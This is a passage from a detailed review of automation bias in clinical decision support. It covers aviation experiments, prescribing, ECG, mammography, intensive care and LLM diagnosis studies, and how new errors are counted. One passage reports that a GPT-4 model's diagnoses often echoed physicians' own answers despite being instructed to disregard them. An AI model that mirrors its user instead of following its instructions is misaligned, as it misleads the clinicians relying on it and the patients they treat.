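# Automation bias in clinical decision support: how often it causes new errors, how serious they are, and why so few studies have measured it

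## Decision support, automation bias and the missing evidence

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice, alerts or interpretations about a particular patient. Hospitals and family practices use it to reduce mistakes, and on the whole it does. But it can also lead clinicians to make mistakes they would not have made without it. One cause is automation bias, in which clinicians use the system's output instead of finding and weighing the information themselves.

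Suppose a general practitioner prescribes fluconazole for a fungal infection to a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Fluconazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, which can cause serious bleeding. The prescribing software normally shows a warning when two drugs interact, but its database lacks this pair, so no warning appears. The doctor might have looked up the combination if writing on paper, but instead assumes that no warning means the drugs are safe together and signs the prescription.

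Tests in the early 2000s found that prescribing software often failed to give warnings when it should have. Fernando and colleagues ran 18 prescriptions, each of which should have triggered a warning, through four commercial British systems. The best system produced seven warnings, two produced four each, and the last produced three. Australia's National Prescribing Service tried 32 risky drug combinations on four systems common in general practice, and each system caught between eight and 16 of them. Those products are about twenty years old, so the results are no guide to today's software. The tests also involved no doctors, so they don't show how often a missing warning changed what a doctor prescribed.

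### The forms decision support takes

Drug interaction warnings are among the most widespread forms of decision support. Electrocardiographs print a computer's reading alongside the heart tracing. Image-analysis software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram or proposes a risk category for it. Clinicians have recently begun to describe cases to large language models, which are trained on text and answer in prose, and ask them for possible diagnoses.

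*Clinical Practice Improvement and Redesign*, a white paper from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), defines decision support more broadly. It counts even an ordering system with no warnings as decision support, because the dose ranges and routes on the menus limit what the clinician can choose. Koppel and colleagues surveyed clinicians at a US hospital whose ordering screen listed doses according to what the pharmacy had in stock. The list was not designed as advice, but 73% of those who answered said they had used it in the previous three months to judge the right dose range for drugs they seldom prescribed.

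### The aviation experiments

The concept of automation bias came from aviation. In the second half of the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, asked whether cockpit automation was removing human error or creating new kinds of it. They described automation bias as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), applied that definition to medicine.

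*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that isolates the effect well. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. Half of them also had an on-screen aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six.

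Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives these figures as 41% and 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the screen. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction. Afterwards, the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%, so exaggerated faith in the aid does not explain these errors, at least not faith they were willing to report.

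The students with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses each on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the other 12. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but would miss about six errors per student that the other group hardly made at all.

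Whether the aid helps overall also depends on how often it is wrong. If students had kept gaining from correct advice and losing from wrong advice at the same rates, the aid would have had no net benefit once it was wrong about one time in five. This calculation is rough, because people would probably rely less on a worse aid, but it shows why a study that omits the system's error rate is hard to interpret.

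Professional pilots did no better than undergraduates when tested in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Aviation Today reports that the warning display showed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators they could check. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, but then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have justified doing so. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that telling pilots they were accountable for their performance made no significant difference, whereas pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Pilots in that study also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared, which suggests that asking clinicians what they recall would be an unreliable way to count such errors.

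The cockpit simulator always displayed the correct information somewhere on the screen, but a doctor who doubts a piece of advice has no source that is guaranteed to be right. Checking may mean another test or a search through the patient's record.

### The terms

An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as the doctor with the warfarin patient did. A commission error is acting on wrong advice or a false alert. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes an incident in which two people each made a commission error. A member of the pharmacy staff accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the order-entry system when the order was for Dilantin, a seizure drug. A nurse then noticed that the display on the dispensing cabinet disagreed with a handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, and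 trusted the display.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks to do and when they are near the end of a shift. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, and researchers have not agreed on a definition that clearly separates the two.

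Four further terms describe the software's own mistakes. A false positive is a result that indicates a problem where there is none; a false negative is a real problem that the system passes over. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the system flags:

sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it correctly leaves alone:

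specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

The best system had a sensitivity of 39% (7 of 18) on Fernando's prescriptions. False negatives can lead to omission errors, and false positives can lead to commission errors. Researchers also calculate the false-negative and false-positive rates for the clinician and software together. If a radiologist starts to overlook tumours that the software has not marked, the pair can be less sensitive than the radiologist alone.

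### The gap as the 2011 review described it

In the systematic review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) made what became the standard complaint that medicine had neglected these errors. They wrote that most research shows better overall performance with decision support, but that there is "often a failure to recognize the new errors" it can introduce. The flight simulator shows how the same system can improve overall performance and still cause new errors. In a medical example, Friedman and colleagues (1999) tested two diagnostic programs and found that consulting them added the correct diagnosis to the doctor's list in 12% of cases and removed it in 6%. Reporting only the net gain would have hidden the cases in which doctors lost the correct diagnosis.

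Goddard, whose thesis contains the full version of the review, searched five databases between September 2009 and January 2010 and kept 74 of the 13,821 papers she found. She included other fields because early searches turned up so little on healthcare. Only about 30 of the 74 papers were clinical, and almost as many were about aviation. Nearly half of the clinical papers concerned software that marks suspicious areas on medical images.

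Goddard concluded that there were "few definitive and deliberate studies" of how inaccurate advice affects the user's decision. Automation bias had mostly been observed in trials designed for other purposes, and few papers reported how often the software was wrong. Only four clinical studies were similar enough to pool, and in these the risk of a wrong decision was 26% higher with wrong advice than with none. Goddard tried to add a deliberate test with her own experiment on 26 general practitioners.

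The selection rules also limited the review by excluding studies that reported only patient outcomes and did not describe how clinicians had used the advice. That is sensible in a review of a psychological effect, but it meant the included papers were unlikely to reveal much about harm.

### What has changed since

The 2011 complaint no longer describes the experimental literature. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested something close to the warfarin case. They gave 120 medical students nine clinical scenarios and a simulated prescribing system, and varied whether its support was correct, incorrect or absent.

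Such experiments have multiplied since 2023. Most use vignettes (written patient cases) or stored medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning, identifies a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced readers gave the correct rating only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. The review considers the comparison sound but warns against applying the figures directly to clinical practice, because the suggestions did not come from a real product. A product on sale would presumably also be wrong less often.

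Language models have prompted new studies. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises reviews from this year in which clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, though the size of the benefit varied widely and the risk of bias was substantial. It treats reliance on wrong advice as a separate concern, and cites a randomised vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues. Another paper from August 2026 names both the benefit and the danger in its title, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Researchers now appear to recognise the new errors.

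Few studies have measured automation bias in the treatment of real patients, and few trace a computer's error through to the treatment it led to. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites one that does. It examined heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, a disorder of heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners followed in 10%.

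The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, reflects this imbalance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. They find evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and judge that the evidence for tasks done with generative AI "has accumulated" since January 2025. They say its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The experiment they describe at most length had 2,784 participants and tested data annotation, not patient care. They don't estimate how often the bias occurs in treatment, and they list limited access to data on real-world AI use among the obstacles to research on AI and human autonomy in general.

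### Existence, frequency and harm

Much of the writing on automation bias conflates three questions that need different evidence. One is whether the effect exists, which several experiments have settled by using deliberately wrong advice and a comparison group.

It is harder to estimate how often automation bias occurs in care, because that depends on both how often the software is wrong about real patients and how often clinicians follow its wrong advice. In experiments, researchers set the software's error rate themselves, a fact that summaries tend to overlook. PSQH, for instance, reported that clinicians overrode their own correct decisions for erroneous advice "between 6% to 11% of the time". That range comes from four studies in which clinicians worked through test cases and questions, and it would change with the quality of the software and the difficulty of the cases.

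The harm the effect does depends on what happens after the error. At a US hospital that Bates and colleagues described in 1999, a new ordering system let doctors prescribe large intravenous doses of potassium without specifying that nurses should give them in portions. The number of potentially life-threatening errors that staff intercepted before they reached a patient more than tripled. The fault stayed in the system for two years, but other checks caught every resulting error and no patient was harmed.

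## What counts as a new error

To count the errors that decision support causes, researchers have to exclude those that clinicians would have made anyway. A new error is therefore one that a clinician makes with the system and would not have made on the same case without it. The comparison is with the same clinician, not with an ideal one or an average colleague. The definition would apply equally to advice from a person, since a colleague's wrong opinion can also lead a clinician to abandon a right answer.

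The doctor who prescribed fluconazole to a patient on warfarin might have looked up the combination if writing on paper. In that case, the missing warning led to a new error. But if the doctor had never heard of the interaction and would not have looked it up, they would have written the same prescription on paper, and the software only failed to help. The patient is in the same danger either way, and the two prescriptions look identical in the medical record.

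Each case can therefore end in one of four ways:

| | Right with the system | Wrong with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the system | Retained answer | New error |
| Wrong without the system | Corrected error | Persistent error |

The overall change in accuracy equals the corrected errors minus the new errors. A net gain of six cases in 100 could mean six corrections and no new errors, or 30 corrections and 24 new errors. In the second case, the 24 patients with new errors are different from the 30 whose errors were corrected.

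### Hard cases

Accepting wrong advice is a new error only if the clinician would have been right without it. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a study of primary care in one Swedish region, covered 988 patients whose heart tracings a computer had labelled with one of these rhythm disorders. The label was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of the wrong labels uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners inappropriately. But the records don't show how the doctors would have read the tracings alone. Some would probably have misread the rhythm too, so the number of new errors is between 0 and 36. A count of commission errors, in which clinicians follow wrong advice, is therefore at most an upper limit on new errors of that type.

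One wrong answer can also replace another. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) the written case and heart tracing of a woman with chest pain. The tracing did not show a heart attack, and she had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. Some residents also received a false computer reading of a heart attack. Of these, 30% recommended urgent revascularisation, a procedure to reopen blocked arteries, compared with 10% of those who received no reading.

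*Article review* (2010), a blog post about the trial, lists three treatment options: revascularisation, maximal drug treatment and minimal drug treatment. Only minimal drug treatment was correct. A resident who would have chosen maximal drug treatment without the computer's reading, but recommended revascularisation after seeing it, switched from one wrong treatment to a more invasive one.

The literal definition of a new error covers this resident, who would not have made that particular mistake alone. But a study that marks answers only as right or wrong will count the case as a persistent error. Most studies of new errors mark answers this way, so they miss any harm done when one wrong answer replaces another. It makes more sense to count these replacements separately and record how serious both errors were, because the second can also be less serious than the first.

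The same trial shows that the result can depend on which decision researchers score. The computer's false reading did not significantly change how residents interpreted the tracing. But among residents who misread the tracing as showing a heart attack or a lack of blood to the heart, 54% of those given the computer's reading recommended revascularisation, compared with 25% of those who were not. So a resident could make a persistent error in diagnosis and a new error in treatment. Southern and Arnsten concluded that studies of interpretation alone will underestimate the effect of wrong computer readings.

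When a clinician is wrong and rejects correct advice, the result is a persistent error, which leaves the patient no worse off than if the clinician had worked alone. Goddard noted in 2012 that medical researchers had studied this kind of disuse far more deliberately than over-reliance. More rarely, a clinician who was right alone might misread correct advice and end up wrong. That would be a new error but not automation bias, because the clinician did not follow the system's output.

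### Asking before and after

The most direct way to fill in the table is to ask clinicians for an answer about each case, show them the advice and ask again. If a clinician changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, the case is a negative consultation.

Goddard found four studies with similar designs that reported how often new errors occurred. The rate was 6% of cases in Friedman's 1999 study of diagnostic programs, 7% in a 2005 study by Westbrook, 8% in a 2003 study by Berner (21 of 272 cases) and 11% in a 2006 study by McKibbon. The physicians in McKibbon's study chose their own electronic reference sources to answer simulated clinical questions, so it only loosely fits a definition of decision support as advice on a particular patient.

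These are percentages of all cases, including those the clinician got wrong before using the system. In Westbrook's study, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before using the system and 50% afterwards. If 7% of all answers went from right to wrong, clinicians changed about a quarter of their initially correct answers (7 out of 29) to wrong ones. They must also have changed 28% of all answers from wrong to right, because the share of correct answers still rose by 21 points.

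Goddard calls negative consultations the clearest measure of automation bias, but she kept these four studies out of her pooled analysis because they had not controlled for the effect. People sometimes change their minds on a second look even without advice. To measure how many right answers clinicians abandon for that reason alone, a study would need a group that answered twice without advice.

Researchers who use this before-and-after design don't always report how many correct answers became wrong. In *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983), nine readers interpreted tracings from 180 patients before and after receiving a computer's report. The report was correct in 76% of cases, and the readers' average accuracy rose from 54% to 62%. The abstract doesn't separate new errors from corrected ones, so new errors could have occurred in anywhere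 from none to 38% of readings.

### Goddard's experiment with general practitioners

For her own experiment, Goddard emailed 3,005 British general practitioners through a mailing agency and asked contacts to pass on the invitation. Only 26 completed the study, so they may not be typical. Each worked through 20 written prescribing scenarios. In each scenario, they chose a prescription, saw advice from a simulated system, and then kept or changed their choice. Goddard made the advice wrong in 156 of the 520 cases (30%) and right in the other 364.

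The doctors were right both times in 235 cases and wrong both times in 190. They corrected 68 wrong prescriptions (13.1%) and changed 27 right ones to wrong ones (5.2%), which raised their accuracy from 50.4% to 58.3%. Fifteen of the 26 doctors made at least one new error. Four doctors said afterwards that they found the system unreliable, yet all four changed some of their prescriptions and two made new errors.

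Goddard also divided the 27 new errors by the 156 pieces of wrong advice, which gives 17.3%, and described this as the share of wrong advice that the doctors followed. But the 156 include cases in which the doctor had already prescribed wrongly. The switching rate covers only the cases with wrong advice that the clinician had right unaided, and is the share of those that the clinician changed to a wrong answer. If the doctors started out right in half of the cases with wrong advice, as they did overall, their switching rate was about 34%. The same 27 errors can therefore be reported as 5%, 17% or 34%, so readers need to check which denominator the researchers used.

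In 95 cases, a doctor changed a prescription from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Another 22 changes replaced one right prescription with another or one wrong prescription with another. Of the 95 changes, 72% were for the better. Since the advice was right 70% of the time, Goddard concluded that the doctors had done no better than chance at telling good advice from bad. With only 95 changes, though, she could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the difference.

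The doctors received correct advice in 364 cases but finished with 303 correct prescriptions, so at least 61 times they saw correct advice and still prescribed wrongly. That is more than twice the number of new errors. If they had accepted all the advice, they would have been right 70% of the time.

The marking adds some uncertainty, because a prescribing problem can have several defensible answers. The raters disagreed on 15% of the unaided answers they marked, which is large compared with a new-error rate of 5.2%. Goddard also warned that the overall percentages ignore differences between participants and might not hold for other doctors.

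### Comparing separate groups

A parallel-group study avoids asking clinicians to answer twice by giving the advice to only one of two groups, ideally assigned at random. Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995) used this design in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, with 40 primary care physicians in Minnesota. All of them evaluated ten written cases with heart tracings, but only half the physicians received the computer's reports. Those with the reports agreed more often with the original patients' diagnoses and spent 25% less time on each tracing. When a report was wrong, they were also more likely to make a diagnosis that matched it.

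This arrangement is closer to ordinary practice, where the computer's reading is usually on the tracing when the doctor picks it up. But it doesn't show which cell a case belongs in. A physician who agrees with a wrong report might have made the same mistake without it. A physician who works without the report gives no sign of how he or she would have responded to it. Researchers observe only two totals:

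errors without the system = corrected errors + persistent errors

errors with the system = new errors + persistent errors

Measuring how many new errors a system causes requires a comparison group that works without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which reports a recent mammogram experiment, compared accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones. Part of that gap exists because right suggestions improved accuracy, rather than because wrong ones caused errors.

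The pooled analysis in Goddard's thesis combines Hillson's and Southern's trials with two other studies. In one, a 2003 study by Tsai, 30 physicians read heart tracings with and without a computer's interpretation. The other, which Goddard cites as Sowan (2006), tested whether nurses noticed medication errors when working from computerised or handwritten orders. The table gives Goddard's figures for the number of wrong answers in each group.

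| Study | Wrong with the system | Wrong in the comparison group | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson and colleagues | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| Southern and Arnsten | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 |

The risk ratio is the share of wrong answers with the system divided by the share without it. The pooled figure of 1.26 is a weighted average of the four studies, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.44. The comparison matters because physicians also make errors without the system. In Hillson's results, physicians with a wrong report erred 87% of the time, but physicians without the report erred 70% of the time.

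Goddard describes the Southern trial inconsistently. She writes that the residents' interpretations were wrong on 56 occasions with the computer's reading and 49 without. But 56 and 49 are the sizes of the two groups. The trial's percentages confirm this, since 30% of the first group (17 of 56) and 10% of the second (5 of 49) recommended revascularisation.

The table has 112 and 98 answers for the same trial, exactly double the group sizes. The analysis probably counts every resident twice, once for interpreting the tracing and once for choosing a treatment. *Article review* reports that 48 residents misread the tracing. The only split of those 48 that fits the published percentages is 28 with the computer's reading and 20 without. Adding the residents who recommended revascularisation gives 28 + 17 = 45 and 20 + 5 = 25, the numbers in the table.

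The double counting combines two very different results. Residents given the false reading were about three times as likely to recommend revascularisation, but only about 1.2 times as likely to misread the tracing, and that smaller increase could easily be due to chance. The double counting has much less effect on the crude totals. Counting each resident once, by treatment, gives 54.7% wrong with the system and 42.5% without it, a gap of about 12 percentage points. Counting by interpretation gives 57.7% and 46.6%, a gap of about 11 points.

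Sowan's study is a poor match for the others. *Impact of computerized orders for pediatric continuous drug infusions* (Sowan, Gaffoor and colleagues, 2010), apparently a fuller report of the same work, describes a test of whether nurses could detect wrongly programmed infusion pumps. The mistake was in the pump settings, and the test compared two formats of order rather than wrong advice with no advice. Leaving the study out barely changes the totals, which become 54.4% and 42.7%.

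The confidence interval may also be too narrow. Hillson's 40 physicians contributed 120 answers and Tsai's 30 contributed 360. The analysis appears to treat these answers as independent, although a physician who trusts one wrong report may well trust the next.

### How many new errors the totals allow

The pooled totals can still put limits on the number of new errors. Clinicians with wrong advice erred in 54.1% of answers and the comparison groups in 42.3%. Suppose the groups were otherwise alike, so that the clinicians with wrong advice would also have erred 42.3% of the time on their own. Subtracting one total from the other removes the persistent errors, which appear in both:

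new errors − corrected errors = 54.1% − 42.3% = 11.8%

The corrected share cannot be less than zero, so new errors made up at least 11.8% of answers. They cannot have made up more than 54.1%, because that is the share of all errors with the advice. The two extremes look like this:

| Share of answers given with wrong advice | Fewest new errors | Most new errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retained answers | 45.9% | 3.6% |
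| New errors | 11.8% | 54.1% |
| Corrected errors | 0% | 42.3% |
| Persistent errors | 42.3% | 0% |

Both columns give exactly the totals the studies observed. The range is even wider when expressed as a switching rate. Clinicians would have been right without advice in 57.7% of cases, and wrong advice could have turned between a fifth and 94% of those correct answers into errors.

The upper limit is unrealistic because it assumes that every clinician who would have been wrong unaided answers correctly after wrong advice. This may sometimes happen, for instance because the advice prompts a closer look at the tracing, or because clinicians don't always give the same answer to the same case. If one in ten unaided errors became right answers this way, new errors would make up about 16% of answers. Goddard's general practitioners changed a right answer to a wrong one in a similar share of the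 cases with wrong advice (17.3%), although they were prescribing and most of the pooled studies involved heart tracings.

Even the lower limit is uncertain, because the studies were small. If the comparison groups' error rate is held at 42.3%, the confidence interval for the risk ratio implies a minimum between about 5% and 19%. These figures apply only to cases in which the advice was wrong. The negative consultation rates of 6% to 11% include cases in which it was right, so the two are not directly comparable.

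### Whether answering first reduces reliance

The before-and-after design avoids this uncertainty, but it may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. A clinician who has already studied a tracing and written down a diagnosis can compare it with the computer's reading, and may be reluctant to change their mind. If so, these studies will find fewer new errors than occur when clinicians see the advice first.

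The problem is probably worse for omission errors. Suppose researchers ask the doctor with the warfarin patient to choose a prescription before turning on the software. The doctor, knowing that no warning can appear yet, may look up the combination. In ordinary use, the doctor might have skipped that check because no warning appeared, but here the doctor has already done it before the software runs.

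*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who saw an AI model's opinion before answering with physicians who saw it afterward. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4, a large language model, that the researchers had instructed to compare its diagnoses with the physician's. Twenty-seven physicians saw the model's opinion first. The other 43 answered with conventional resources, then saw the model's opinion and could revise their answers.

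Physicians who answered before seeing the model's opinion scored 75%, then 82% after seeing it. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%. The three-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps in care, the physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

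The model alone scored close to 90%, so physicians who relied on it more would generally have done better. The 8.9-point difference would therefore be expected if answering first reduces reliance. But the two groups received different advice. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case, and the model's output often followed them, even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first and 3% of the time when the model had gone first. Physicians who answered first may have gained less because the model repeated their ideas.

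Physicians who committed to an answer first were still influenced by the advice. Fourteen of the 43 who did so typed nothing into the model beyond the required text, and all 14 changed something after reading its output. Across all 43, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the number of cases in the analysis.) The falls amount to 8% of cases, which happens to be within the range of the older negative consultation rates. But 11 of the 12 falls were by a single point on a four-point scale, so some may be answers that went from fully to partly correct.

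The trial does not show whether answering first protects clinicians from wrong advice in particular. Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors in the model's output, and the physicians who saw that output first gave no unaided answers, so their new errors cannot be counted. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and compare how many physicians in each group finish with the wrong answer.

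## Commission errors: following wrong advice

If a computer labels a normal heart tracing as atrial fibrillation, and a doctor accepts the label and prescribes a blood thinner, the doctor has made a commission error. The doctor may not have checked the tracing, may have checked it but missed the small, regular waves before each heartbeat that contradict the label, or may have seen the waves and decided the computer was more likely to be right.

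The patient receives the same drug in each case, but preventing the error requires different remedies. A rule that doctors must read the tracing first would help a doctor who hadn't looked at it, but not one who saw the conflict and deferred to the computer. The doctor who deferred needs to know how often the computer gets this rhythm wrong.

### Telling the routes apart

Software logs show which records and reference sources a clinician opened, so they can reveal that no check took place, but not whether the clinician read what was on the screen. Eye tracking comes closer because it records where a person looked and for how long. But a doctor who looks at the waves without registering them may have the same gaze pattern as one who registers them and defers to the computer.

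To separate those two, researchers have to ask for reasons quickly, because later accounts can be unreliable, as with the pilots who "remembered" confirming signs after a false engine warning. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) describes a survey that asked straight after each decision. Doctors looked at 20 chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung, first without an AI's markings and then with them. They then said whether they would order a CT scan, and one of the four possible answers was that the AI had made them drop the scan. That answer shows that a doctor deferred to the AI, but not why.

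### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used eye tracking in a realistic simulation where 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw doses that appeared to come from an AI and could revise the first choice.

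The researchers invented all the AI's recommendations. Two of the six were unsafe because they called for extreme overdoses or underdoses. The first recommendation was always safe, so that the doctors would start with some trust in the system. After each one, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also includes cases in which the doctor only asked for a senior opinion.

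The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data looked at the AI's screen 37% more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They did not look more at the chart, the monitor, the patient or the AI's explanations of its advice. Most doctors therefore seem to have noticed that something was wrong and rejected the advice without going back to the patient's data. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, which gave them something to compare the advice with. Festor and colleagues don't report gaze separately for the few doctors who let unsafe advice through, so it isn't known how they came to do so.

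Doctors who reject a recommendation may still move towards it. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses, however, shifted less after unsafe advice than after safe advice. There is no agreed correct dose for treating sepsis, so the researchers could not count how many of these changes were errors.

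The 83% figure probably overstates how often doctors would stop unsafe advice, because the unsafe doses were easy to recognise. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, according to the companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2025). Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses could have inflated the figure. They had also told the doctors in the study that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively, which may have encouraged caution.

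### The mammography benchmark

Radiologists were much worse at resisting wrong advice in the experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The table combines the accuracy figures with each group's size and experience, which come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

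| Group | Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column does not give the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists followed. BI-RADS has several categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category.

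Two features of the design affect these results, probably in opposite directions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. But 12 of the other 40 were wrong, which gave them many chances to become suspicious. Radiologists might rely even more on a product that rarely errs.

The inexperienced radiologists don't seem to have become very suspicious of the AI. They gave it a median accuracy rating of nine out of ten, although 24% of its 50 suggestions were wrong, and rated their own skill at two out of ten. Reading times also fell during the session, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes the researchers' concern that radiologists who trust an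 AI may stop thinking critically about its results. Faster reading would fit that concern, but people also get faster with practice, and the experiment did not track where the radiologists looked.

The 30% error rate also makes the overall damage look larger than it would be with a more accurate product. The inexperienced group's figures imply that these radiologists would be right on about 62% of mammograms at that rate, and on about 77% if only 5% of suggestions were wrong and they behaved the same way.

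### Accuracy compared with unaided work

Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without suggestions, so their experiment can't show how many of the errors were new. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, included a baseline without AI input. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Two of the cases came without any AI input (Physician's Weekly, 2023).

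The researchers used standard AI models and models with a deliberate, systematic bias. Patient Safety Learning's summary of the same title (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% above baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3% when they saw a biased model's predictions. This fall is a net figure, so the share of new errors could have been larger. Because each clinician's baseline came from different cases, the trial can't show which right answers a clinician would have abandoned.

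Jabbour and colleagues also tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from following wrong advice. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. The explanations did not undo the damage from the biased models. In principle, an explanation should help a clinician who has checked the case but missed its conflict with the prediction, because it can expose the prediction's faulty basis. The result agrees with the intensive care simulation, in which unsafe advice did not lead doctors to look more at the explanations.

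In both studies, researchers planned the wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead used the errors of a working AI. Twenty-eight pathology staff, 25 of them qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimates on screen. The team had trained the AI on one set of breast cancer images and then also used it on images from two other sets. It was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest.

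Laboratories need to know whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for genetic testing. If it has too few, the test can miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, a participant whose unaided estimate had been correct switched to an incorrect one that agreed with the AI. These negative consultations make up 6.8% of the total, which the researchers round to 7%.

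The switching rate is higher, but it can't be calculated exactly because the published totals don't show how many correct judgements were followed by wrong advice. The rate would be 14% if such judgements made up half of the 560, and 34% if they made up a fifth.

Participants also followed the AI from the wrong side of the 25% threshold to the right side, but only 29 times, so by that measure changes that followed the AI did slightly more harm than good. But the average distance between participants' estimates and the true percentage fell from about 14 points to 12.

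Some of the 38 might have happened without the AI, since a pathologist who gives 22% one day could give 27% two weeks later. The study had no group that made both estimates without the AI.

### Moving towards a number

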